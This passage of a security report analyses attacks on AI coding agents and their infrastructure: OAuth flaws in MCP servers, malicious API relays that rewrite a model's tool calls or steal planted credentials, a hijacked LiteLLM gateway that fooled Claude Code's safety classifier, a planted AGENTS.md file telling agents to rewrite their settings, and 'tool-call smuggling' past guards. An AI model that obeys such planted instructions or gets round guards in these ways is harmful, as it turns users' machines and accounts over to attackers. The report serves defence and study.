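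3. The client fetches the chosen authorization server's own metadata, including its login address.
4. The client obtains a client ID, the name by which the authorization server will know it.
5. The client invents a random secret, called a verifier, and opens the user's browser at the login address. The address contains a hash of the verifier and the name of the MCP server that the token is for.
6. The user logs in and approves the request. The browser returns to the client with a short-lived authorization code.
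7. The client exchanges the code and the verifier for an access token, and attaches the token to each later request.

The verifier is part of PKCE. Someone who intercepts the code in step 6 cannot use it, because the authorization server also requires the verifier, and only the verifier's hash has passed through the browser. MCP clients must refuse to continue if the authorization server's metadata does not list support for PKCE.

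The MCP server's name in step 5 limits where the token works. An MCP server must reject any token that was issued for a different server, so a malicious server cannot simply take a token it receives and use it on the user's mail. (Servers that forward tokens anyway are a problem of delegated permissions.)

### mcp-remote and the login address

In steps 1 to 3, the client follows addresses that the remote server supplies. In CVE-2025-6514, which the security company JFrog disclosed in July 2025, a client trusted such an address too much. The affected program, mcp-remote, lets AI applications that can only start local servers use remote ones. The application launches mcp-remote and communicates with it over stdio, while mcp-remote passes the messages to a server on the internet and handles the login.

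To begin the login, mcp-remote took the login address from the authorization metadata and passed it to the operating system to open in a browser, without checking that it was an ordinary web address. On Windows, the address went through a command shell, so a malicious server could put a command in it and the shell would run that command with the user's permissions. On other systems, an attacker could start programs but had less control over their arguments. The flaw has a severity rating of 9.6 out of 10, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

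The attack happens before the user logs in or the model calls any tool. TLS helps prevent someone on the network from replacing a legitimate server's login address and attacking the client in the same way, which would be possible over plain HTTP. It does not help against a malicious server, because the certificate correctly identifies the server that sent the command.

The fix is to accept only web addresses with an expected scheme, such as `https`, and to open them without a shell. The client trusted data from the other end because it came as part of the login. The same mistake can let a script disguised as a login address steal a local proxy's token.

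### Five revisions of the authorization rules

MCP began as a way to connect local tools, and its designers added the rules for remote servers in stages. The table follows Zhou and colleagues for the November 2024 and June 2025 revisions, and the text of the specification for the other three.

| Revision | Is authorization required? | Main rules for those who implement it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No | No mandatory rules for remote servers |
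| 26 March 2025 | Optional | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE; HTTPS for authorization endpoints; clients should be able to register themselves |
| 18 June 2025 | Optional | Servers name their authorization server in a metadata document and reject tokens issued for other servers |
| 25 November 2025 | Optional | Clients should identify themselves by a web address; self-registration becomes a "may" |
| 28 July 2026 | Optional | Clients check the issuer of a login response and keep credentials separate for each authorization server; self-registration is deprecated |

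The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional and requires OAuth 2.1 only of implementers who support authorization. Zhou and colleagues describe the revision more broadly, as making OAuth 2.1 mandatory for authentication over HTTP. Leaving authorization optional is partly justified, since a server that only returns public weather data doesn't need to identify its callers.

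A website that offers "log in with" some larger service can usually register with that service once, by hand, but an MCP client's developers cannot know in advance which servers users will add. The March 2025 revision therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which a client requests an ID from an authorization server without human involvement. This is open to any client, including an attacker's, unless the operator adds restrictions.

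Under the replacement, a Client ID Metadata Document, the client's ID is an HTTPS address. The Model Context Protocol requires the document at that address to list the redirect URIs that the client may use, and the authorization server must check each login request against the list. An attacker can still publish such a document, but only on a domain they control, so they cannot use a well-known application's ID to have authorization codes sent to their own website.

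### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

The most important authorization change in July 2026 addresses a weakness that arises when one client deals with many authorization servers. Agentic AI Foundation, the body that now hosts MCP, presents it as part of making the relationships between clients, servers and authorization servers explicit. The attack, called a mix-up, could go like this:

1. The user adds a malicious MCP server. Its metadata names an authorization server that the attacker runs, and the client starts a login there.
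2. The attacker's authorization server redirects the browser to the login page of an honest one, such as the one that protects the user's mail. It passes along the client's ID, which is not secret, and the hash of the verifier.
3. The user sees a genuine login page and approves.
4. The honest authorization server sends a code back to the client.
5. The client started this login with the attacker's service, so it sends the code and the verifier there.
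6. The attacker exchanges them for a token to the user's mail.

PKCE does not stop this attack, because the client mistakes one authorization server's reply for another's and sends the verifier to the attacker. The attack works even if every connection uses HTTPS with a valid certificate.

The remedy is for the authorization server to include its name in the reply, in a field called `iss`. Before opening the browser, the client must record the expected issuer's name from metadata it has validated. When the reply arrives, the client compares the two names and must not send the code anywhere if they differ. In the example, the client would have recorded the attacker's name but received the mail service's, so it would stop at step 5.

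The comparison must be exact, character by character. A client may not ignore a trailing slash or a difference in capitalization, presumably because any such allowance could make two different issuers count as the same. If the issuer names differ in an error reply, the client must not display the error message, since the attacker might have written it.

The protection is incomplete for now because authorization servers only "should" include the issuer field. If the field is missing, the client rejects the reply only when the authorization server's metadata states that the server includes it. In a mix-up, the client checks the metadata of the authorization server with which it started the login. The attacker wrote that metadata and can leave out the statement, so whether the attack works depends on whether the honest authorization server includes the field. According to the Model Context Protocol,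 a later revision is expected to change this "should" to a "must", which would allow clients to reject every reply without an issuer.

A related rule in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* requires clients to store saved credentials under the issuer's name and prohibits reusing them with another authorization server. If an MCP server switches to a new authorization server, the client has to register again.

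### How many servers ask for credentials

To find remote servers, Zhou and colleagues searched Shodan and a similar search engine, FOFA, for text and headers typical of MCP. They found 28,715 distinct combinations of IP address and port, sent each one the opening message of an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers reviewed a random 100 of these by hand and found that only one was not a real MCP server.

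Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 2,312 (29.00%) required a static token or API key, and 2,428 (30.45%) used OAuth. The 40.55% figure may be slightly low, because 32 servers in the OAuth group later turned out to require no authentication.

Padilla, an independent researcher, drew candidate servers from eleven sources, including package registries, MCP directories and public logs of TLS certificates. Four rounds of scanning between 15 and 24 July 2026 confirmed 640 servers, and Padilla ran security tests on 414 of them. Of those, 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

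The figures of 40.55% and 91.8% can look like a sharp deterioration within a few months, but they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues' figure counts servers that require no credential of any kind. Padilla's counts servers without OAuth, which includes those with API keys or static tokens. Both studies contain enough detail for a fairer comparison:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
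| No credential required | 3,233 of 7,973 (40.55%) | 106 of 464 (22.8%), in the round of 21 July |
| No OAuth | 5,545 of 7,973 (69.5%) | 380 of 414 (91.8%) |

By the stricter measure, Padilla found proportionally fewer open servers than Zhou and colleagues. Padilla's higher figure for missing OAuth is probably partly due to how the servers were selected. The scanner confirmed a server only after completing an MCP handshake, and Padilla did not test servers that answered with an authentication error. This would have excluded many servers that enforce OAuth from the first message, raising the share without OAuth among the rest.

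The 91.8% includes servers that use API keys or static tokens, which offer some protection, so it is not the share of servers open to strangers. However, Padilla reports that the static tokens described in the study's security advisories were often predictable or empty, and an empty token leaves a server open in practice.

Padilla's counts also varied widely. Confirmed servers rose from 140 on 18 July to 464 on 21 July, although the list of candidates had grown by only 13%, which suggests that changes in the scanning affected the totals. Three days later, 193 of the 464 (41.6%) no longer responded. Padilla interprets this as a sign that developers put servers online and take them down without a security review. Some surely do, but a scanner cannot distinguish a deleted server from one that is temporarily down or has blocked the scanner.

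Neither study covers every remote server. Padilla cites an estimate from Censys, an internet-scanning company, that more than 21,000 MCP endpoints were publicly accessible in May 2026. These data exclude servers inside company networks, so they can't show whether those servers are better protected.

### What the open servers expose

An open server is dangerous only if its tools give access to something strangers should not reach. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. They do not report the sample size, so readers cannot derive a reliable percentage from the result.

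One server in the selection gave access to a company's customer records. The company had meant it for internal use but had mistakenly left it without any authentication, so anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The flaw was assigned CVE-2025-61510. An attacker doesn't need to use an AI agent or mislead a model, because the server answers a plain request for the tool.

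Padilla also tested the server software for vulnerabilities, which led to 68 reportable findings. They include SQL injection, in which a caller slips database commands into an argument, and path traversal, which reaches files outside the intended folder. Padilla had published 19 of the advisories by the time of the paper, and the other 49 were still under embargo. Across the confirmed servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that could run shell commands without access controls. Missing authentication makes such flaws much worse because anyone on the internet can try to exploit them.

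The evidence for individual findings varies. In one case, Padilla gave a tool the address of an internal service that cloud computers use to obtain credentials. The tool took 11.9 seconds to respond instead of the usual 0.3. Padilla treats this as confirmation that the server tried to reach the address. This interpretation is plausible, but the delay is not evidence that an attacker could have read the credentials.

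### Flaws in servers that do use OAuth

Servers that require a login can still implement it incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. This result depends heavily on how they selected those servers.

The researchers started from the 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic client registration, because registering by hand with the others would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, and 573 that they could not test, including 316 behind strict enterprise access controls. They dropped seven more because the login completed without any user action, which left 119, about 5% of the OAuth servers.

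The 119 are therefore servers that let unknown clients register and let outside researchers complete a login. This excludes servers whose operators approve each client by hand and those that admit only a company's own staff. The finding that every server had a flaw thus covers only the most open part of the OAuth population, and operators of the excluded servers may have been more careful in other ways too.

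The selection matters most for the commonest problem. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the tested servers, all of which had been chosen because they offered dynamic registration. A typical attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker registers a client and gives their own website as the redirect URI.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the authorization server's real login page, with this client's ID in it.
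3. The victim logs in and approves, and the authorization server sends the code to the attacker.

PKCE does not stop this attack, because the attacker started the login and so has the verifier. The victim's best chance of catching it is to notice on the approval page where the authorization code will be sent, but some servers did not show the address. This omission belongs to a second group of flaws, which also includes accepting logins with weak PKCE or none. Flaws in this group affected 85.7% of the servers.

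If an operator followed MCP's March 2025 recommendation and accepted registrations from anyone, with any redirect URI, their server would have had the registration flaw, so the protocol is partly to blame. Client ID Metadata Documents should help, since the approval page can show a domain that the client's developer controls. However, Model Context Protocol acknowledges that they do not prevent one program on the user's computer from posing as another when the redirect URI is a local address. Authorization servers must therefore display the redirect URI's host name, and should add a warning if it is local.

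Zhou and colleagues checked all 379 of their tool's alerts by hand and discarded 54 as false. The remaining 325 flaws are confirmed missing or weak checks. Many could lead to a stolen account, but the study does not show how many would do so in practice. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not carry out any attack that would have touched real users' data.

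## Model API relays that can read and change responses

The second premise is that everyone who decrypts a message forwards it without changing its meaning. A relay between an agent and a model provider can easily break this premise because it handles every tool call in plaintext before the agent framework runs it. Researchers have caught a few relays doing so, and other researchers have tested how much damage a relay can do by changing a single line.

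### Why people use relays

A relay gives developers one address and one key for models from several companies, so they don't need a separate account, key and message format for each. The relay authenticates the caller, picks an account with a provider and forwards the request. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that this also puts quotas and billing in one place.

Other users choose relays because they want a lower price or live where a provider does not sell its models. Crosley (2026) reports in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* that relays are especially common in regions where providers restrict direct access, charge a lot for it or cap its use. Sellers offer relay access on Taobao and Xianyu, two Chinese online marketplaces, and public communities share free relays. The software for running a relay is also free. One template for it, New API, had 1.25 million pulls by July 2026,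 according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

The category therefore includes Amazon Bedrock as well as an anonymous online seller. Both can read and change the same messages, but a customer has some recourse against Amazon.

A relay may also buy its access from another relay. In an example that Crosley repeats, a developer pays a Taobao reseller, who uses keys from a larger aggregator. The aggregator sends requests through OpenRouter, which passes them to the company running the model. Each of these parties has the plaintext. The developer configured only the connection to the reseller and cannot see the parties beyond it.

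### Permission to read and permission to alter

A relay needs access to unencrypted messages to find the name of the requested model, choose a provider, replace the customer's key with the provider's and count the usage for the bill. If the framework encrypted everything for the model provider, the relay could not determine where to send the request.

Unlike an attacker on the network, the relay does not have to defeat TLS, so stricter checks on the connection do not help. Accepting only one particular certificate helps a framework confirm that it has reached the right relay, but does not show what the relay does with the response.

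Users who configure a relay agree to let it read their messages and do some rewriting, since it may have to convert a response from one provider's format to another's. They have not agreed to let it change which command their computer runs, or to let its operator use a password that appears in the traffic. TLS cannot enforce these limits, because a relay that can decrypt a response can also send a different one.

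Luo and colleagues call this the response-path integrity gap. Better vetting can reduce the chance that a relay operator cheats, but the framework would still have no way to detect it.

### How rewriting differs from prompt injection

Prompt injection works only if the model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in its input, and providers train their models to recognize and refuse such instructions. An attacker who controls a relay can edit the model's answer after the model has finished, so this training can't prevent the edit.

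The relay can replace the tool name or an argument in a tool call. If the model refused a request, the relay can add a tool call to the refusal. It can also change the flag that indicates whether the model has stopped, so that the framework continues.

Some attacks need information that only appears during the task, such as the location of a file. Luo and colleagues describe a relay that divides the attack into steps, forwards the model's genuine responses while they are useful, and changes them only once it has the information the attack requires. After the last step, it resumes forwarding everything unchanged.

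Crosley describes a subtler version that targets commands that install software. The relay changes the name of a popular package to a misspelled one that the attacker has used to publish a malicious package. The command still downloads from the official registry, so a filter that checks only the web address will allow it. The package may stay on the machine for later sessions, even if the developer has stopped using the relay.

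A relay can also copy the credentials it finds in messages without changing the messages. Its customers would see no sign of this in the traffic, and a digital signature on the response would not prevent it.

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether common agent frameworks would accept altered calls by connecting a purpose-built malicious relay to OpenClaw, OpenCode, Codex and Claude Code. None of the four checked where a call came from. According to Crosley, in tests of 1,000 requests for each type of attack and framework, rewritten commands arrived in a valid format every time, and commands with a substituted package 99.6% of the time. These figures measure compatibility, so a permission prompt or a sandbox, which limits what a program can access, might still have stopped the commands.

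### What 428 relays did

The same study tested relays that were already in use. Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 paid relays on Taobao, on Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley describes the test in four stages:

1. The researchers registered an account with the relay and obtained a key.
2. They ran a coding agent through the relay on a random selection of tasks that involved shell commands, package installation and file changes.
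3. They executed every tool call that came back, inside a sandbox that recorded network connections, file changes and new processes.
4. A separate analysis agent reviewed anything suspicious and classified it as benign rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

The traffic also contained bait, including working Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials that nobody had a legitimate reason to use, and the private key to an Ethereum wallet with a little money in it.

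| Behaviour | Paid relays (28) | Free relays (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Hid the injection until a condition was met | 0 | 2 |
| Passed on an AWS credential that someone then used | 0 | 17 |
| Passed on an Ethereum key that someone then used to empty the wallet | 0 | 1 |

A relay counted as injecting code only if a call it returned contained a command or package that an attacker controlled; reformatting a response did not count. An AWS credential counted only if later activity on AWS could be traced to it. The stolen Ethereum was worth less than 50 dollars.

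A customer who tried either of the two relays with hidden injections for a few minutes would probably have found nothing wrong. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only when the project was written in the programming languages Rust or Go and the agent appeared to be in "YOLO mode", in which it runs commands without asking the user.

The researchers could have missed relays in the same way. They ran a limited number of tasks, so they would not have caught a relay that misbehaves only after its thousandth request or when it sees a particular company's name. The nine they found are therefore a minimum for this sample.

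### How far the sample reaches

These counts don't give rates for relays in general, because the sample was not random. Most of the relays came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and most of the free ones use one of two open-source templates, sub2api or new-api. The study excludes company gateways and invitation-only services. Crosley adds that Liu and colleagues mention OpenRouter and LiteLLM as background but did not test them.

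The sample also provides little evidence on whether paid relays are safer than free ones. The injection rate was 3.6% among paid relays (one of 28) and 2% among free relays (eight of 400), but with so few paid relays, their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%. No paid relay led to the use of an AWS credential, but if paid relays were as likely as free ones to do so, a sample of 28 would still contain no such case about 30% of the time.

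The results also do not show which operator rewrote a call or used a credential. If a relay forwards its traffic to a second relay, either operator could have done it. The outcome is the same for the customer, but the seller may also be a victim.

Several reports have given wrong counts. Risky Bulletin's *Malicious LLM proxy routers found in the wild* counts 28 malicious routers, apparently by adding nine, two and 17, but the two with hidden injections are already among the nine. Crosley's article at first stated that 17 of the 28 paid relays had used planted AWS credentials. All 17 were free relays, and the article was corrected in October 2026. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* counts 18 relays that abused credentials, which is right only if the relay that lost the Ethereum key is not one of the 17. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks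 in the LLM routing layer* reports the categories correctly.

Between 18 and 27 of the 428 relays injected code or led to the misuse of planted secrets. The exact number is unclear because one relay may appear in more than one of the published counts.

### A leaked key and weak decoy relays

Liu and colleagues ran two further studies on how using a relay can be dangerous even when its operator is honest. In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that relay operators frequent. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

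The researchers could not always tell whether a relay operator, an unrelated person, or someone further along a chain of relays had used the key. The danger is clearest if a relay was using it, because the relay's customers could not know that the key's owner could read their traffic.

For the second study, they set up decoy relays with known weaknesses on 20 domains and with weak passwords on another 20 internet addresses. The decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorized access attempts from 147 addresses. Many of these may have been routine scanning, which any machine on the internet attracts. But other people's relays then began to send real traffic through the decoys:

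- The decoys served about two billion tokens.
- They received 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines.
- The traffic contained 99 different credentials.
- In 401 of the 440 sessions, or 91%, the agent executed commands without asking.

Anyone controlling the decoys could have injected a command into each of the 440 sessions. In the 401 sessions (91%) that approved everything automatically, the simplest rewriting would have been enough, without triggers or careful disguise. The users had presumably chosen some other relay and could not have known that their work was passing through a research project. The 91% figure may not hold for Codex users as a whole, since people who use cheap relay chains may take more risks in general.

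OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarizes a later, similar incident involving a different group, reported on 31 August 2026 by the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet. Someone found a decoy that imitated a language model service and included it in an offering of "free" models. A real coding agent then connected and sent its session history, the output of file commands, its working directories and a list of its tools. The decoy never tried to make the agent run anything, but a malicious operator in the same position would have had enough information to choose a plausible command.

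### Attack experiments on five models

Liu and colleagues measured how often relays misbehave, and Luo and colleagues studied how that misbehavior affects the user's work. Luo's team ran its own relay on new-api and tested it with three proprietary models (from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic) and two open-weight models.

In the main attack, the relay changes one field that the framework will execute. It can then send the altered draft back to the same model, using the user's own key, and ask it to reword the surrounding text to match. The developer then reads an explanation that the expected model did write. The extra model call roughly doubles token use on the affected turns, and one statistical test still flagged 54.2% of the reworded runs.

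The researchers compared this attack with honest runs, ordinary prompt injection, and a relay that alters the request on its way to the model. The tasks were real bugs in the Django web framework, taken from the SWE-bench dataset, and 100 programming problems per model from the APPS dataset. Every task had public tests that the developer could see and a security check that only the researchers could see.

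| Condition | Django: public tests passed | Django: security check failed | APPS: public tests passed | APPS: security check failed, among solutions that passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest relay | 58.1% | 10.5% | 65.4% | 0.0% |
| Prompt injection | 47.7% | 21.6% | 50.6% | 16.6% |
| Relay changes the request | 53.3% | 55.6% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Relay changes the response | 51.7% | 69.0% | 62.4% | 99.7% |

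The APPS results are the paper's strongest evidence. The attack barely reduced the share of solutions that passed their tests, from 65.4% to 62.4%, yet nearly all of the passing solutions contained the planted weakness. A developer who relied on the tests would have had almost no warning. Across all tasks, including those the agent failed, the attack succeeded 72.6% of the time.

The Django results are weaker than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, the attack defeated the security check in 69.0% of cases "with public tests still passing", but the tests passed in only 51.7% of runs. If both figures cover the same runs, between 21% and 52% of them passed the tests and failed the security check, which is still alarming.

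There are other reasons to treat the Django figures as rough. The researchers started with 18 bugs and kept the 12 for which they could reliably force a harmful edit, so the rate for Django bugs in general would probably be lower. Testing five models on these bugs gave 60 instances, and all the headline rates come from single runs. The five models' attempts at the same bug are also not independent.

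The text and tables disagree in places:

- The share of honest Django runs that passed the tests is 61.0% in the text and 58.1% in the table.
- Prompt injection on APPS succeeded 12.4% of the time in the text and 16.6% in the table. The two figures may use different denominators.
- The paper gives 60 Django instances in one place and 58 in another. A rate of 69.0% fits 40 out of 58 but no whole number out of 60.
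- The abstract has about 88% of mainstream agents allowing a custom relay, while the survey found 23 out of 25, which is 92%.

With 40 successes in 58 attempts, the 95% confidence interval would be about 56% to 79%, slightly wider than the published 57.6% to 77.4%. These discrepancies don't undermine the main finding, because the gap between the attack and the honest runs is far larger, but they make it unwise to rely on any Django percentage to the decimal point.

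### Results outside programming

Luo and colleagues also used Agent Security Bench, a set of tasks in which agents play ten professional roles. The table gives the share of tasks in which each attack succeeded.

| Model | Direct prompt injection | Relay changes the response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.1% | 95.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 94.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 60.0% | 99.4% |
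| GLM-5.1 | 38.8% | 94.4% |
| Average | 42.6% | 89.1% |

Injection through tool results did even worse, at 28.1%. Luo and colleagues warn that the comparison between rewriting and prompt injection is not like for like, so the figures don't show that rewriting is twice as strong an attack. Prompt injection has to overcome the model's training to resist it, while a relay that rewrites responses does not. A prompt injector may also only need to publish a web page, whereas an attacker who rewrites responses must already control a relay that the victim uses.

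The comparison supports the narrower conclusion that training a model to resist prompt injection will not protect its user from a relay, because the relay acts after the model has answered. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted direct injection best of the five models, but rewriting by the relay still succeeded on 61.9% of its tasks.

On AgentDojo, another test of general agents, rewriting succeeded in 72.5% of 949 cases. The agents also finished 50.3% of the users' own tasks, compared with 11.4% under prompt injection. This makes rewriting harder to notice, since users are more likely to investigate an agent that fails to do what they asked.

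### A one-line change to Django

Luo and colleagues traced one attack from start to finish with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The attack involves how Django displays text written by visitors. If someone enters a script in a comment box, the website must not send it to other visitors as working code. Django's `conditional_escape` function prevents this by replacing special characters, so that a browser displays the script as text instead of running it. The `mark_safe` function leaves the text unchanged and marks it as not needing these replacements.

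The attack on the Django bug numbered 16873 went as follows:

1. The user asked Claude Code to fix a bug in a filter that joins pieces of text.
2. The model wrote a correct fix. It left a separate function, `escape_filter`, returning `conditional_escape(value)`, as it should.
3. The relay changed that line to return `mark_safe(value)`. It left the function's written description alone, so the change looked intentional.
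4. Claude Code applied the edit and ran the tests. They all passed, because they check whether the software works as described and not whether it is secure.
5. The agent reported a verified fix.

A website using this version could now send one visitor's script to another visitor's browser, where it could act with the second visitor's login. This well-known vulnerability is called stored cross-site scripting. The attack worked with all five models.

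According to Luo and colleagues, neither the tests, the agent's report nor the list of changes revealed the problem. The claim about the list of changes is debatable, because the altered line appears there and a reviewer who knows Django should be suspicious of an escaping function that returns `mark_safe`. However, a reviewer might not look, since the user asked about a different function and the tests had passed. The paper proposes that the provider sign the parts of a response that the framework executes, which would have let Claude Code reject the altered edit before applying it.

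### Takeover of a LiteLLM gateway

The relays described so far were either malicious from the beginning or sent their traffic through another relay. A company can avoid both problems by running its own relay, often with LiteLLM, an open-source program that gives access to more than 100 model providers. But anyone who breaks into LiteLLM can then read and change responses just as a malicious relay could.

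Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three flaws that let an ordinary user take over the server:

- Each user's key could carry a list of the functions it was allowed to reach. The list was supposed to narrow the user's permissions, but one check also treated it as a grant. A user could create a key that listed everything.
- With that key, the user could edit their own account record, including the field for their role, and become an administrator.
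- Administrators could upload small Python programs to filter messages. LiteLLM tried to confine these programs, but they could escape and run any command on the server.

Obsidian Security reported the flaws on 19 February 2026. The company behind LiteLLM patched them in stages, and version 1.83.14-stable, released on 25 April, was the first to contain every fix.

The researchers then used the server to attack a developer who had connected Claude Code to it. LiteLLM lets operators add their own functions through callbacks, which are pieces of code that run at set points while it handles a request. Callbacks can also rewrite a response, and they do not appear in LiteLLM's administration pages. In the demonstration, the developer typed only "hello", and a malicious callback replaced the model's reply with a tool call that gave the attacker remote control of the developer's computer.

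Claude Code was running in auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each tool call is safe enough to run. The classifier did not stop the attack because the request to it went through the same gateway. The callback altered the context of the safety check to make the action look permitted, then removed the traces from the next message to the provider. A safety check that depends on a model's answer offers little protection against a relay that carries that answer.

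This was a demonstration. Patching the three flaws does not remove callbacks, which have legitimate uses, so an attacker who gets control of a server by other means could still install one. Obsidian Security notes that administrators of current versions can still run commands by registering a stdio MCP server, because LiteLLM's list of approved programs includes `npx`. It therefore recommends treating administrator access to LiteLLM as access to the whole machine.

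Attackers are already trying to get that access. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes requests for LiteLLM servers to test a connection to an outside machine, using the server's own master key as the password. A server that ran the test would send the attacker the key that controls it. Each source address was active on a single day and typically sent exactly 159 requests, which suggests an automated campaign. The captured requests don't show how many servers sent their keys.

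Crosley describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-84377, which allowed any logged-in user to have LiteLLM send its provider keys to an address of their choice. The fixes came out in August 2026. Stolen provider keys are less dangerous to the company's developers than a stolen master key. They let a thief run up bills and use the company's accounts, but they do not put the thief between the developers and the model. (Attackers have also reached LiteLLM's users through a malicious release of the package itself.)

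### Changing the address an agent uses

An attacker who cannot break into a relay may be able to make the agent use a different one. Claude Code reads the address for its model requests from a setting called `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`. A company needs this setting to send requests through its own gateway, but anyone else who can change it can also choose where the agent's requests go.

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) reported in *Caught in the Hook* that opening someone else's code could send a developer's Claude Code requests to an attacker. The attacker could put their own address in a Claude Code settings file in the repository. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a new repository, but Anthropic's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), acknowledged that the program sent requests to the attacker's address before it showed the question. Those requests could include the user's API key.

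The flaw, CVE-2026-21852, has a severity rating of 5.3 out of 10, and Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65 in January 2026. The rating reflects the information an attacker could obtain, mainly the key. An attacker could in principle do more by forwarding the requests to Anthropic and returning the answers. The agent would then seem to work normally while its traffic passed through a relay the developer had never chosen. Every connection could still use TLS with a valid certificate.

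An attacker can also try to have the agent edit its own settings instead of supplying a settings file. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes an `AGENTS.md` file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. When a coding agent starts in a folder, it looks there for a file with this name and follows its instructions. This one looked like engineering notes but told the agent to rewrite its own configuration. Forever Security noticed the file when its software stopped the agent from installing a known malicious package.

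A web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click and set the file's name. Operating systems block downloaded programs until the user approves them, but they do not treat a text file as a program. The researchers reproduced the attack with Claude Code and with Codex, which they tested using the original file in an isolated virtual machine. *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*, by rulestack, reports success rates of over 90% for Codex and about 50% for Claude Code. Unlike a relay's rewriting, this attack depends on the model following instructions, which may be why the rates differ.

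According to Forever Security, the changed configuration can make the agent install malware or hand over its login token. An attacker could redirect model requests with the same kind of edit, since the API address is also a setting. An attacker who can already run commands on the computer may not need a relay, but a changed address could remain after someone removes the malware.

The evidence that websites are spreading such files is weaker than the evidence that the method works. The company's explanation is that a web page delivered the file, but it did not observe this, and nobody knew how the file had reached the customer's computer. Its estimate of how many people are exposed is also unclear. The company says that about half of customers run an agent inside the Downloads folder, but elsewhere in the report it gives half as the share of companies whose employees use such agents at all.

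## When two components read the same call differently

Premise 3 is that every component reads the same bytes as the same call. This matters most for the guard, which decides whether a call may run, and the executor, which runs it. The guard may be a policy gateway, a filter for confidential data or a person who clicks "approve". If the guard and the executor read a call differently, the executor can take an action that the guard did not approve, even if nobody alters the message after the check.

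Suppose a tool that books a meeting room receives these arguments:

```
{"day": "Monday", "day": "Friday"}
```

JavaScript keeps the last copy of a repeated name, so an executor written in JavaScript books Friday. Some other parsers keep the first, so a guard that uses one of them approves a booking for Monday. Neither program breaks the JSON standard, so testing either one alone would not reveal the problem.

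In November 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz gave the name "tool-call smuggling" to the deliberate use of differences in how two components read the same call. They named it after HTTP request smuggling, an older attack in which two web servers interpret one request differently.

### A cancelled reservation

The main demonstration uses an airline task from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. A user asks an agent to cancel reservation I3EHXC, and an attacker controls a gateway that the agent's tool call passes through.

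1. The attacker picks the argument that decides the guard's verdict. Here it is the reservation number, which the guard compares with the reservations the user owns.
2. The gateway rewrites the call to contain two numbers. It puts another customer's reservation under `reservation_id` and the user's own under `Reservation_ID`.
3. The guard uses the standard JSON decoder of the Go language, which ignores capitalization in names and keeps the last match. It finds the user's own reservation, approves the call and logs it.
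4. The executor uses an official MCP SDK that accepts only the exact name. It cancels the other customer's reservation and refunds $1,203.

A hostile relay could replace the reservation number, but a guard behind it would refuse the call because the new reservation belongs to someone else. Smuggling gets past the guard, and the audit log shows an approved cancellation of I3EHXC. If operators also logged what the executor received, they could discover the attack, but only after the cancellation.

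### Six kinds of disagreement

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz identify six ways for two components to get different calls from the same bytes:

| Kind | Two possible readings |
|---|---|
| Repeated or disguised names | The first copy counts, or the last; names that differ only in capitals are the same field, or different ones |
| Type conversion | "12" in quotation marks is text, or the number 12 |
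| Escapes and Unicode | A filter that scans the raw text sees a numeric code; a JSON parser sees the letter it stands for |
| Cut-off streams | A message that breaks off inside the number 12 is incomplete, or is a call with the value 1 |
| Schema interpretation | A component ignores a field that the schema does not declare, or passes it to the tool |
| Call identifiers | The guard matches its approvals to calls by their order, the executor by their IDs |

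They built attacks from four of these kinds, leaving out type conversion and cut-off streams.

They also gave identical inputs to twelve parser configurations and five schema validators. The parsers included those of Python, Go, the agent framework LangChain and two official MCP SDKs. Of the 55 pairs of deployed parsers, 43 disagreed on at least one of 22 inputs with repeated or disguised names. The two SDKs agreed on all 22, but in a second set of 22 inputs, which tested types, there were 21 that one SDK accepted and the other rejected. The researchers designed both sets to provoke disagreement, and ordinary inputs produced none. The results therefore show that an attacker can often find an input that two parsers read differently.

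Components can disagree about a call even when there is no attacker. Among 4,693 distinct tool schemas from public MCP servers, 558 (11.9%) led to different arguments or verdicts in different components. In nearly all of these, some components filled in default values for missing arguments and others did not. The difference is harmless unless the guard's decision depends on a missing value.

### What each attacker can deliver

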